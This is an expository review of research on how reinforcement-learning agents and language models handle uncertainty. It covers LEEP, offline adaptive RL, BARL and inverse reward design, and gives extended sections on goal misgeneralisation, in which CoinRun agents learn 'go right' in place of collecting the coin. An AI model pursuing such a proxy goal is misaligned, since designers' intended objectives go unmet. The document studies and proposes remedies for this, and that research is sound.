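Uncertainty about M does no harm if one policy is best in every plausible world, just as the hidden shape did not matter to a car that had to stop for a red light anyway. Ghosh and colleagues use a small example to prove that a policy that is best in *nearly* every plausible world is not always nearly as good. An agent can "stay", which always gives a reward of 0, or "switch". Switching gives a reward of 1 at every step in world A and −c in world B.

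If world A has a probability of 0.99 and c is 200, always switching is the best policy with 99% probability, but its expected reward is 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per step. An agent that chooses at random loses half as much, and one that always stays loses nothing. However small the probability of world B, a large enough c makes always switching worse than choosing at random. The braking example has the same structure, except that here the loss recurs at every step.

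The best policy overall may also be one that is not the best in any single possible world. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are, or it can look through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows in a new zoo, even though each zoo's map, read correctly, would lead it straight to the otters.

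In a second small example, two worlds are equally likely, and the agent has two ways to switch. The first gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, and the second does the reverse. Either one loses 0.5 per step on average, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, even though staying isn't the best action in either world. This is a problem for any method that trains one policy per plausible world and then takes a vote, because no policy would vote to stay.

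Memory changes the answer in this example. An agent that remembers could try the first switch once, at an expected loss of 0.5, learn which world it is in, and collect 1 at every later step. The trial is worthwhile unless the agent heavily discounts future reward. A plug-in agent would skip the trial, just as it would not listen for the tiger.

### Randomness in the wrong places

A memoryless agent may need to act randomly, and many training methods encourage this by rewarding *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the agent's choices are. Ghosh and colleagues show that this can fail badly, using an example in which the agent walks down a branching tree, going left or right at each level. The goal is at the far left end of the bottom row in one world and at the far right end in the other, and the two worlds are equally likely. If the agent reaches the wrong place, it starts again from the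 top.

The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, so each descent succeeds with probability 0.5. A deterministic agent goes to the same end every time, so in one of the two worlds it never succeeds. Suppose instead that an agent is random at every fork and takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each fork after the first. Its chance of success per descent is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19, with ten levels, and about 0.003 with fifty. The agent needs randomness only at the first fork, where it is uncertain, but a general reward for entropy does not distinguish that fork from the others.

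In a task like the guessing game, entropy rewards produce exactly the right policy, the square-root policy, only if the probabilities of the options happen to have a particular relation to the rewards used in training. There is no reason to expect that relation to hold when the pictures vary in difficulty.

### LEEP: several policies that must stay close

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible worlds for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), works like this:

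1. Draw levels at random from the training levels, allowing repeats, to make four overlapping sets. Each set stands in for one plausible world.
2. Train one policy on each set, letting it collect experience only there.
3. Combine the four into a linked policy. For each action, take the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescale so that the results sum to one.
4. Update each policy to earn more reward, minus a penalty for differing from the linked policy.
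5. Repeat from step 2, and use the linked policy on new levels.

The rewards enter through PPO, a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. In symbols, policy i minimises

L_PPO(πᵢ) + α E[ KL(πᵢ ‖ π_link) ],

where KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and α, which Ghosh and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty.

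Step 3 gives a lot of influence to a single policy that differs from the rest. If three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, averaging them gives right a probability of 0.3, while the linked policy gives it 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues chose this rule so that the linked policy keeps any action that at least one policy might still take.

The penalty is based on a proof that the combined policy's return is at least the average return of the separate policies in their own worlds, minus a term that grows with how much those policies differ from the combined one. If four policies each memorised their own levels, their average return would be high, but the subtracted term would also be large.

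However, LEEP has no memory, so its target, in terms of the guessing task, is the best memoryless policy, which makes 0.8 wrong guesses compared with 0.2 for elimination.

Ghosh and colleagues tested it on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. It trains on 200 levels and is tested on levels drawn from all those the game can generate. They picked Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. They compared it with a single PPO agent that received an entropy reward.

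Over five training runs per game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO's average and varied less from run to run. In all four games, LEEP had a smaller gap between training and test scores, and its training scores were at least as high as PPO's.

The PPO agent trained on 50 Maze levels got worse on new mazes as training went on, and it finished below the random policy it had started from. What it learned from those 50 mazes hurt its performance on others. LEEP avoided the decline.

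LEEP might beat PPO just because it has four networks instead of one, although its four policies shared the same amount of game experience as the single PPO agent. To check, Ghosh and colleagues removed the parts of LEEP one at a time. An ensemble of four independently trained policies, without the penalty, did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so some of the gain comes from having several policies. Averaging the policies in step 3 also did worse than taking the highest probability. The theory allows many ways to combine the policies, so LEEP's success is partly due to choosing a good one. Distral, a similarly structured method designed for learning many tasks at once, sped up training but did not improve results on new levels.

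Neither the Procgen games nor the clothing pictures involves a distribution shift in the strict sense. The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels and are unfamiliar only because 200 levels are a small sample. LEEP's results are evidence that keeping uncertainty helps when training data are scarce. They do not show how well LEEP would perform on levels that the training generator could never produce, such as the ones researchers made by moving the coin in CoinRun, another Procgen game.

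### What memory adds

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) reintroduces memory, this time in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything for itself until training is over. One of the paper's tasks is a version of the guessing game, in which a picture indicates which of a room's four doors is unlocked. An agent that misreads the picture and has no memory keeps pushing at the same locked door for the rest of the episode.

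The usual safeguard in offline learning is to be *conservative*, penalising any action the log covers poorly. Suppose the log of a city's traffic has many trips on the main roads and a few quick ones on side streets. A naive learner takes the side street and may get stuck. A conservative learner always takes the main road. An adaptive learner starts down the side street and turns back if it is blocked. The conservative agent has kept its uncertainty in a sense, but it uses that uncertainty only as a reason to avoid the side street, so it never finds out whether the shortcut works.

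They prove that the best policy needs only two inputs, the current state and a weight for each plausible world,

b(M) = P(M | h, D) / P(M | D),

where h is what has happened so far in the episode. A weight above 1 means that the world has become more credible since training ended. When an agent pushes a door and finds it locked, the weight of every world in which that door was open falls to zero, and the agent moves on to another.

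*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of this approach. It begins with an example in which an agent chooses between two slot machines over 100 plays. The logged data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently conservative agent plays that machine every time. An agent that averages over its uncertainty tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever seems better. This loses a little if the second machine is worse, but the gain if it is better is much larger.

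Their full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the log and lets the agent practise inside them. Each practice run uses a single model, and the agent has to work out which one from its own experience. Its memory covers the whole episode. Ni and colleagues tested removing the memory and, separately, adding a penalty for uncertain actions, with most of the design unchanged. The scores below are averages on simulated robot tasks, and higher is better.

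| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory | With memory and an uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| D4RL robot hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| D4RL ant in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

This is nearly a matched test of whether remembering evidence helps. Memory helps enormously in the mazes and modestly on two other benchmarks, but it does not improve results on NeoRL. The penalty lowers all four averages at this strength, but it nearly doubled the score on one hopping dataset, from 54.2 to 105.8, at the best strength for that dataset.

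NEUBAY does less well against the best conservative methods. It scores 80.1 against 83.6 on the first benchmark, 64.7 against 73.3 on the second, and 28.8 against 64.9 across all six maze datasets. Its performance depends on the log. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour, 5 of 7 that recorded fair behaviour with reasonable variety, and only 3 of 15 that recorded fair behaviour with little variety. A narrow log gives the 100 models little to learn from, so the models are bad and averaging over them does not produce a good posterior.

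### Language models asked to try again

Language models can also repeat a wrong guess. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths problems, giving it one attempt per problem and rewarding correct answers. They then gave it five attempts per problem and told it to try again after each mistake. On about 70% of the problems it failed to solve, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

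They attribute this to training that concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If a model ignores the feedback and gives one wrong answer with probability 0.95 on each attempt, it will give that answer five times in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. They also looked at models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers fell after training in every case. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for one 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

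To address this, Liu and colleagues let the model make several attempts during training and tell it to "try again" after each wrong one. The model therefore makes mistakes in training and earns reward for a good second answer. Its success rate within five attempts was up to 14% higher than that of the model trained on single attempts. The single-attempt model drew its five answers independently, so the comparison is close to the one between a memoryless random policy and a policy that can rule answers out. On other subjects, the model trained on several attempts usually did better and occasionally did worse.

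Repetition can also have causes other than lost uncertainty. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied very small language models that call software tools. Adding a failed call and its error message to the model's context, which is the usual practice, raised the probability of repeating that call, out of four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that gave no verdict, 83% of the effect remained. The models mostly repeated the failed call because its text was in their context.

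Deleting the failed call from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then had the same context that had led it to make the call. The DQN agent failed the same way. Describing the failure without quoting the call worked, as did blocking any call that had already failed, which rules out wrong guesses on the model's behalf. A repeated guess can therefore have at least two causes, a record of the mistake in the agent's context or the lack of one.

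Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply the Bayes-adaptive approach to language models. Their method, BARL, samples five solutions to each training problem and treats their answers and the correct answer as hypotheses. As the model reasons, BARL weights each hypothesis by the model's probability for that answer, multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the rewards the hypothesis predicts differ from those observed. The training signal for each reasoning step is the step's value averaged over the hypotheses using these weights, so a step can earn credit for pursuing a plausible answer that turns out to be wrong.

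Their theoretical argument is the same guessing game. If four answers are equally likely, a policy that cannot respond to feedback finds the right one with probability 1/4, while a policy that rules answers out always finds it. They prove that this advantage can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the solution. But the argument assumes that the model is told whether each attempt succeeded, whereas in a maths test it has to detect its own mistakes.

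The measured gains are much smaller than the theory allows. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, BARL beat the better of two standard training methods by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. It reached its answers with less text, up to 50% less than one of those methods. Reconsidering more often did not mean better answers, since an untrained base model reconsidered its work more often than the BARL model and got fewer problems right.

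### Keeping a belief about the shift itself

Zhang and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with a genuine distribution shift. A small network was given one of three symbols, 0, 1 or 2, and earned a reward if it wrote that symbol three times in a row within 29 steps, just enough to try every possible triplet. The symbol was always 0 or 1 in training and always 2 in the test. A network trained the standard way memorised 000 and 111 and failed the test. A network trained with BARL, which rewarded moving to a new triplet once an earlier one had failed, did well.

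The agent did better still when the researchers narrowed the hypotheses to 000, 111 and 222, a list that includes the correct test answer. They knew which kinds of change were possible and put them in the hypothesis space, so the agent had other answers to try when those from training failed.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty caused by an incomplete log from changes in the environment after the log ends. They argue that agents that will keep learning after training should come out of it with memory, a tendency to explore and the ability to correct themselves, because an action whose probability training has pushed close to zero is hard to recover later. This is a position paper and reports no new experiments. A posterior over environments that fit the log addresses the uncertainty from missing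 data, but it addresses later changes only if some of those environments include them.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, build the change into the agent's beliefs. They start from a causal model, which records what directly affects what in the environment, and represent a shift as an alteration to one or more of its parts. Their example is a delivery rover trained in a city with mild weather and then sent somewhere with different friction and visibility. The rover keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over the current state s and the shift σ that may have occurred, and updates it by

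b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o) Σ T(s, a, s′; σ) b(s, σ), summed over the old states s.

This is the belief update for an ordinary POMDP, except that each possible shift has its own transition probabilities.

Suppose the rover gives normal ground a probability of 0.9 and ice 0.1, and its wheels slip on 10% of moves on normal ground and 60% on ice. After one slip, the probability of ice rises to 0.4. After a second slip it rises to 0.8, and the rover should slow down. A rover that kept only its best guess would set the probability of ice to zero after the first slip, and later slips could not raise it.

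Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, even with the shift added to the belief, the best achievable value over a fixed number of steps is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Many existing POMDP solvers depend on that shape, so they still apply. Planning is no easier than in an ordinary POMDP, and there is more to keep track of.

The rover also needs a set of possible shifts and a model of what each would do. Even then, observations may not identify the shift. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The results look the same either way. Ceriscioli and Mohan offer proofs but no experiments, so they leave open how such a planner would behave when the real shift is missing from its set.

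## Game agents trained where two goals coincide

The rover in the last example was uncertain about the ground but not about its goal. When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, an agent may learn the wrong one. Researchers have studied this problem closely in a simple video game called CoinRun.

### A coin that is always at the right-hand end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of each level, with deadly obstacles between it and a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward in every level.

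Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.9 for "go right", perhaps because that goal is simpler, and 0.1 for "get the coin". Both goals predict the reward in each training level equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged, even after a million levels. A single level with the coin in the middle and a reward for touching it would reduce the probability of "go right" to zero.

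In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent under shift but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. In a capability failure, the agent instead dies or gets stuck.

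Langosco and colleagues define "pursues a goal" by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is seeking some reward or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but reward-seeking still explains its path better. In simulations on a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation is impractical in a large environment, so in CoinRun they had to judge the goal from the agent's behaviour.

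A shortage of training levels does not explain the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with almost 100 million training levels and a network that had memory. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. The original agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had a small effect on their behavior.

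### The kind of variety that helps

Those 100 million levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it far less often in the test, and increasing that percentage reduced the failures further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

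Langosco and colleagues trained a game agent, a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and these mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

The same ambiguity can arise when a program learns from a person's choices. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past bookings. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. In both bookings the assistant sees, she chose a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. Her dislike of stops explains both choices, so they reveal little about the other two weights. Weights of −5 for stops, +2 for night flights and +1 for price fit her bookings just as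 well. An assistant that settles on those weights then books the worst flight on offer.

### Which goal the agent picks up

The actor in the CoinRun agents, which chooses actions, learned to move right, while the critic, which predicts future reward, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Neither learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times the agent reached it.

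In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 different pairings. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young also scored each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairings they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. An agent's response to an ambiguous goal is therefore partly predictable, but the rule that predicts it may not carry over from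 one set of mazes to another.

Such preferences are not the same as uncertainty about the goal. An agent that chooses red crosses over blue ones 70% of the time may have no estimate of which its designers wanted, and may not change its behaviour when it gets evidence about what they wanted.

### Keeping both goals open

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a standard agent that keeps jumping against the far wall with the coin in view behind it. It is stuck much like the agent that kept giving a picture the same wrong label. An agent that still considered both goals possible would have nothing to lose by turning back for the coin, since it has already gone as far right as it can. It would also have evidence that reaching the wall was not the goal, because the level is still running, whereas in training it ended there.

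They developed an alternative at Aligned AI, a start-up in Oxford. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations brought a reward and which did not.
2. Let the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right and receiving no reward, and save images from the first 50 steps.
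3. Compare the new images with the old ones and produce two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
4. Either maximise the average of the two, or show a person one typical high-scoring image for each and ask which is right.
5. If the person picks one, train for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using that candidate as the reward.

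Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they ran a policy that picks at random among three ways of moving right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the policy that just moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Just moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
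| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% | 16.20 |

In the first row, a character running right touches the coin by accident more than half the time. Most of the standard agent's 59.13% is therefore not evidence about its goal, and its small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Keeping both goals open raised the standard agent's score by 6.29 percentage points, and the person's answer raised it by another 6.28. The person provided a single bit of information by choosing between two images. An agent that had already settled on "go right" would have had no reason to ask, just as the plug-in agent had no reason to listen for the tiger.

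However, the comparison is uneven, because the ACE agents had access to unlabelled test levels and the one that received the person's answer also practised on them. The standard agent had neither advantage. Giving it the same extra practice, with a reward for going right, would have shown how much of the gain came from practice alone. Practice may have contributed little, since it lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The unlabelled levels matter more, because step 3 can separate the two goals only if some levels have coins away from the wall. ACE therefore does not show that an agent can keep both goals under consideration the first time it encounters a moved coin.

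ACE is also proprietary, and the company that owns it reported the results. The paper does not explain how step 3 produces its two candidates, so other researchers cannot check or reproduce the most important step from the paper. It gives one score per agent, with no spread over repeated training runs. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending and that the company had just raised $730,000 from investors. Armstrong told him that ACE made good progress even with half of the 50 levels, and that the aim was to need none. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper's full title refers to "solving" goal misgeneralisation. The paper does not report how many of those misses were deaths and how many happened because the agent ran past the coin.

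Kahn also cites the Tempe crash as an example of the same problem, saying that Uber's training data included pedestrians only in crosswalks. Federal investigators instead attributed the system's handling of crosswalks to a design decision.

### Training models to disagree

Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as using unlabelled data and diversification, which means training several models that fit the same data in different ways. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method of this kind designed for classifying images and text. Its example is a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier can score perfectly by looking at either the animal or the background, and the training labels give no reason to prefer one.

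DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Every head has to fit the labelled training pictures. The heads also make predictions for unlabelled pictures from the new setting, where a cow may be standing on sand, and DivDis pushes those predictions apart. It minimises

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ),

where L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the training pictures and I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled pictures, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. R(fᵢ) discourages a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label, and the two λs set the strength of each term.

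The second term rewards independence rather than disagreement, because a head could disagree with another on every new picture by always giving the opposite answer, while still relying only on the background. One head's answer would then determine the other's, so their mutual information would be high. Two heads make independent predictions if one relies on the animal, the other relies on the background, and the new pictures combine animals and backgrounds at random.

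DivDis then collects labels for the pictures where the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. For the cow and camel classifier, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised that only to 36.0%. DivDis, with two heads, scored 82.4%.

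This result points to a weakness in ensembles, which are often used in place of the posterior. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy rule. If both members of an ensemble rely on the background, neither represents the other hypothesis, so no amount of labelling can select it. LEEP would probably have the same weakness in CoinRun, since each of its four policies would train on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

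*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis's performance depends heavily on how often the misleading link between label and background still holds in the unlabelled pictures. If nearly all the new cows are also on grass, the heads have little to disagree about. The paper also found that neither DivDis's measure of diversity nor that of a rival method, D-BAT, was best in every case. DivDis also did badly on one task with photographs of faces, scoring 55.0% on the worst group when its settings were tuned using labels for the groups that matter. Lee and colleagues compare this with 81.1% for an earlier method that trains only one final model, a figure reported by that method's developers. Without those labels, DivDis still scored 55.0%, while the earlier method scored 40.6%.

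### Asking for help too late

An agent that cannot settle on a goal by itself could ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the right-hand end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

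They first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the probability of the agent's most likely action and the entropy of all its action probabilities. With each measure, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, and no measure was clearly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level.

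All five measures describe uncertainty about which button to press. An agent trained to go right has no such uncertainty as it passes a coin, whichever goal its designers intended. Its action probabilities spread out only when it reaches the wall, a situation that training never covered because the level would have ended there.

Trinh and colleagues next tested an anomaly detector, which learns what training observations look like and flags those that differ too much. One version used the raw image, and another used the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes from the image just before choosing an action. Both did better than the measures of action uncertainty, though the raw-image version did only barely better.

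They then had the agent ask for help at random, with the same probability at every step. For the same number of requests, this clearly beat all five measures of action uncertainty and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well because the requests came throughout the level, so the expert often took over before the agent had missed the coin. Since random asking ignores uncertainty, the benefit of help in this experiment is poor evidence that the agent had useful uncertainty.

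They trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins to see how much better the timing could be. Each helper decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act. One received the raw image, and the other received only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than any earlier method and better than the expert playing alone, but they switched to the expert at very different moments.

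| What the helper saw | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the image asked only when there was a coin. The helper that saw the agent's features asked about half as often with a coin present as without one. Trinh and colleagues found that this second helper was responding to ledges, where the agent must decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy even for a helper that could not detect coins. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

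If that is right, the agent had no uncertainty about the coin to keep or discard, because it did not represent the coin. When its features are the same with and without a coin, no decision rule based on them can respond to the coin, whether the rule uses the whole posterior or only the best guess. The information was lost during training, where the coin's position never varied and the agent could earn every reward without tracking it.

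The evidence for this is indirect. A helper's failure to use the coin shows only that the coin was hard to find in the features, which may still contain some trace of it. Trinh and colleagues looked only at the layer just before the output, and an earlier layer may hold more information about the coin. In the original experiment, maps of which pixels affected the critic's prediction sometimes highlighted the coin, although adding or removing the coin made no clear difference to the prediction.

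A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in a wider set of 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests beat more sophisticated methods in several. Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers on the test levels, as in the earlier study. In 15 of the 19 environments, the helpers did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. Their version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels but not the position of the coin, so this result concerns unfamiliar levels in general and is not a second test of goal misgeneralisation.

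### Training on levels where the goals come apart

An alternative remedy is to remove the ambiguity before training ends. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can score perfectly on the unintended goal but badly on the intended one. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is an example. Training on such levels encourages the agent to learn the intended goal, but they may be too rare to have much effect.

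Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that a perfect agent scores 1 on every level. An agent with the wrong goal scores 1 on 99% of levels and perhaps 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.99. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at this agent. If every level the agent meets after training is distinguishing, its average falls to 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that some policy with the wrong goal counts as good enough whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

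They propose judging a policy by its *regret*, which for policy π on level θ is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all policies. Regret is how much worse the agent does than the best possible agent on the same level. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. An adversary picks the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. In the example, the adversary would pick the 1% of levels where the agent's regret is 1, and would keep picking them until the agent improved.

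Picking the levels with the lowest return would work less well, because the adversary could choose unsolvable levels, from which the agent would learn nothing. Unsolvable levels have zero regret, so a regret-maximising adversary does not pick them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes the agent can see everything about its level. A weaker guarantee holds if it cannot.

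Their experiments used three grid mazes, not CoinRun. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% of such levels, and some with fewer. In the second maze, the cheese was usually on a dish, and ordinary training succeeded when about 1% of levels had it elsewhere. The strongest regret-based method, which could also edit levels and was given the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

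Designers seldom know the best possible score, so practical versions estimate it, usually as the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This estimate failed in the third maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. If the mouse had never done well on those levels, its highest return was below the best possible score. Its estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary chose those levels too rarely. The method that edits levels then did worse than ordinary training.

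The approach also needs levels that distinguish the two goals. When the training mix contained none, it worked only if the adversary's edits could create them. The reward also has to be correct in those levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about. If its correctness there is doubtful, Bayesian inference about the intended reward is an alternative.

When these conditions hold, minimax regret training is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that discarding uncertainty makes agents brittle. The trained agent doesn't need to keep any uncertainty about its goal, yet it does well when the cheese moves because training has ruled out the wrong goal. ACE requires less from its designers because it can work with unlabelled levels and one answer from a person, but its published gains are smaller and harder to check.

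It may also matter when in training an agent sees levels that separate the two goals. Brown and Young trained some of their agents on one goal object and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. If the same holds in CoinRun, an agent that has already learned to go right may be slow to learn about the coin when the designers later move it.

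## Planning with a reward function treated as evidence

Minimax regret training needs a correct reward function, which designers often cannot supply. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind. In use, the robot comes to lava, which her reward does not cover, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives across if that is the shortest way. Alice would have seen the same behaviour in training if she had included a heavy penalty for lava, so the missing penalty is no evidence of what she wants. A robot that knows which terrains she had in mind should therefore stay uncertain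 about lava.

### From the written reward back to the intended one

The model describes a route by its features φ, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and scores it by the weighted sum wᵀφ. Alice's true weights are w*, and the weights she writes down, the *proxy*, are w̃. She is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour she truly values on the training map M:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

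Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes the robot takes on that map when it follows w̃. The number β describes how good Alice is at choosing. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over her true weights,

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up exp(β w*ᵀφ̃) over every proxy she could have written. Computing Z exactly means solving a planning problem for each of those proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling some proxies or by pretending that Alice had demonstrated β routes with features φ̃ and inferring her goals from those.

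On a small example map, the short route to the target takes 4 moves, the detour takes 6, and each move has a reward of −1. One cell on the short route is grass in training and lava in use. Suppose Alice's true weight for grass is equally likely to be −5 or 0, β is 1, and she can write a reward that sends the robot round the grass or one that sends it straight across. If her true weight is −5, the detour is worth −6 to her and the short route −9, so she writes the first reward with probability 0.95. If her true weight is 0, she writes it with probability 0.12. A robot that receives the first reward should therefore raise its probability for the −5 weight from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or 0.89.

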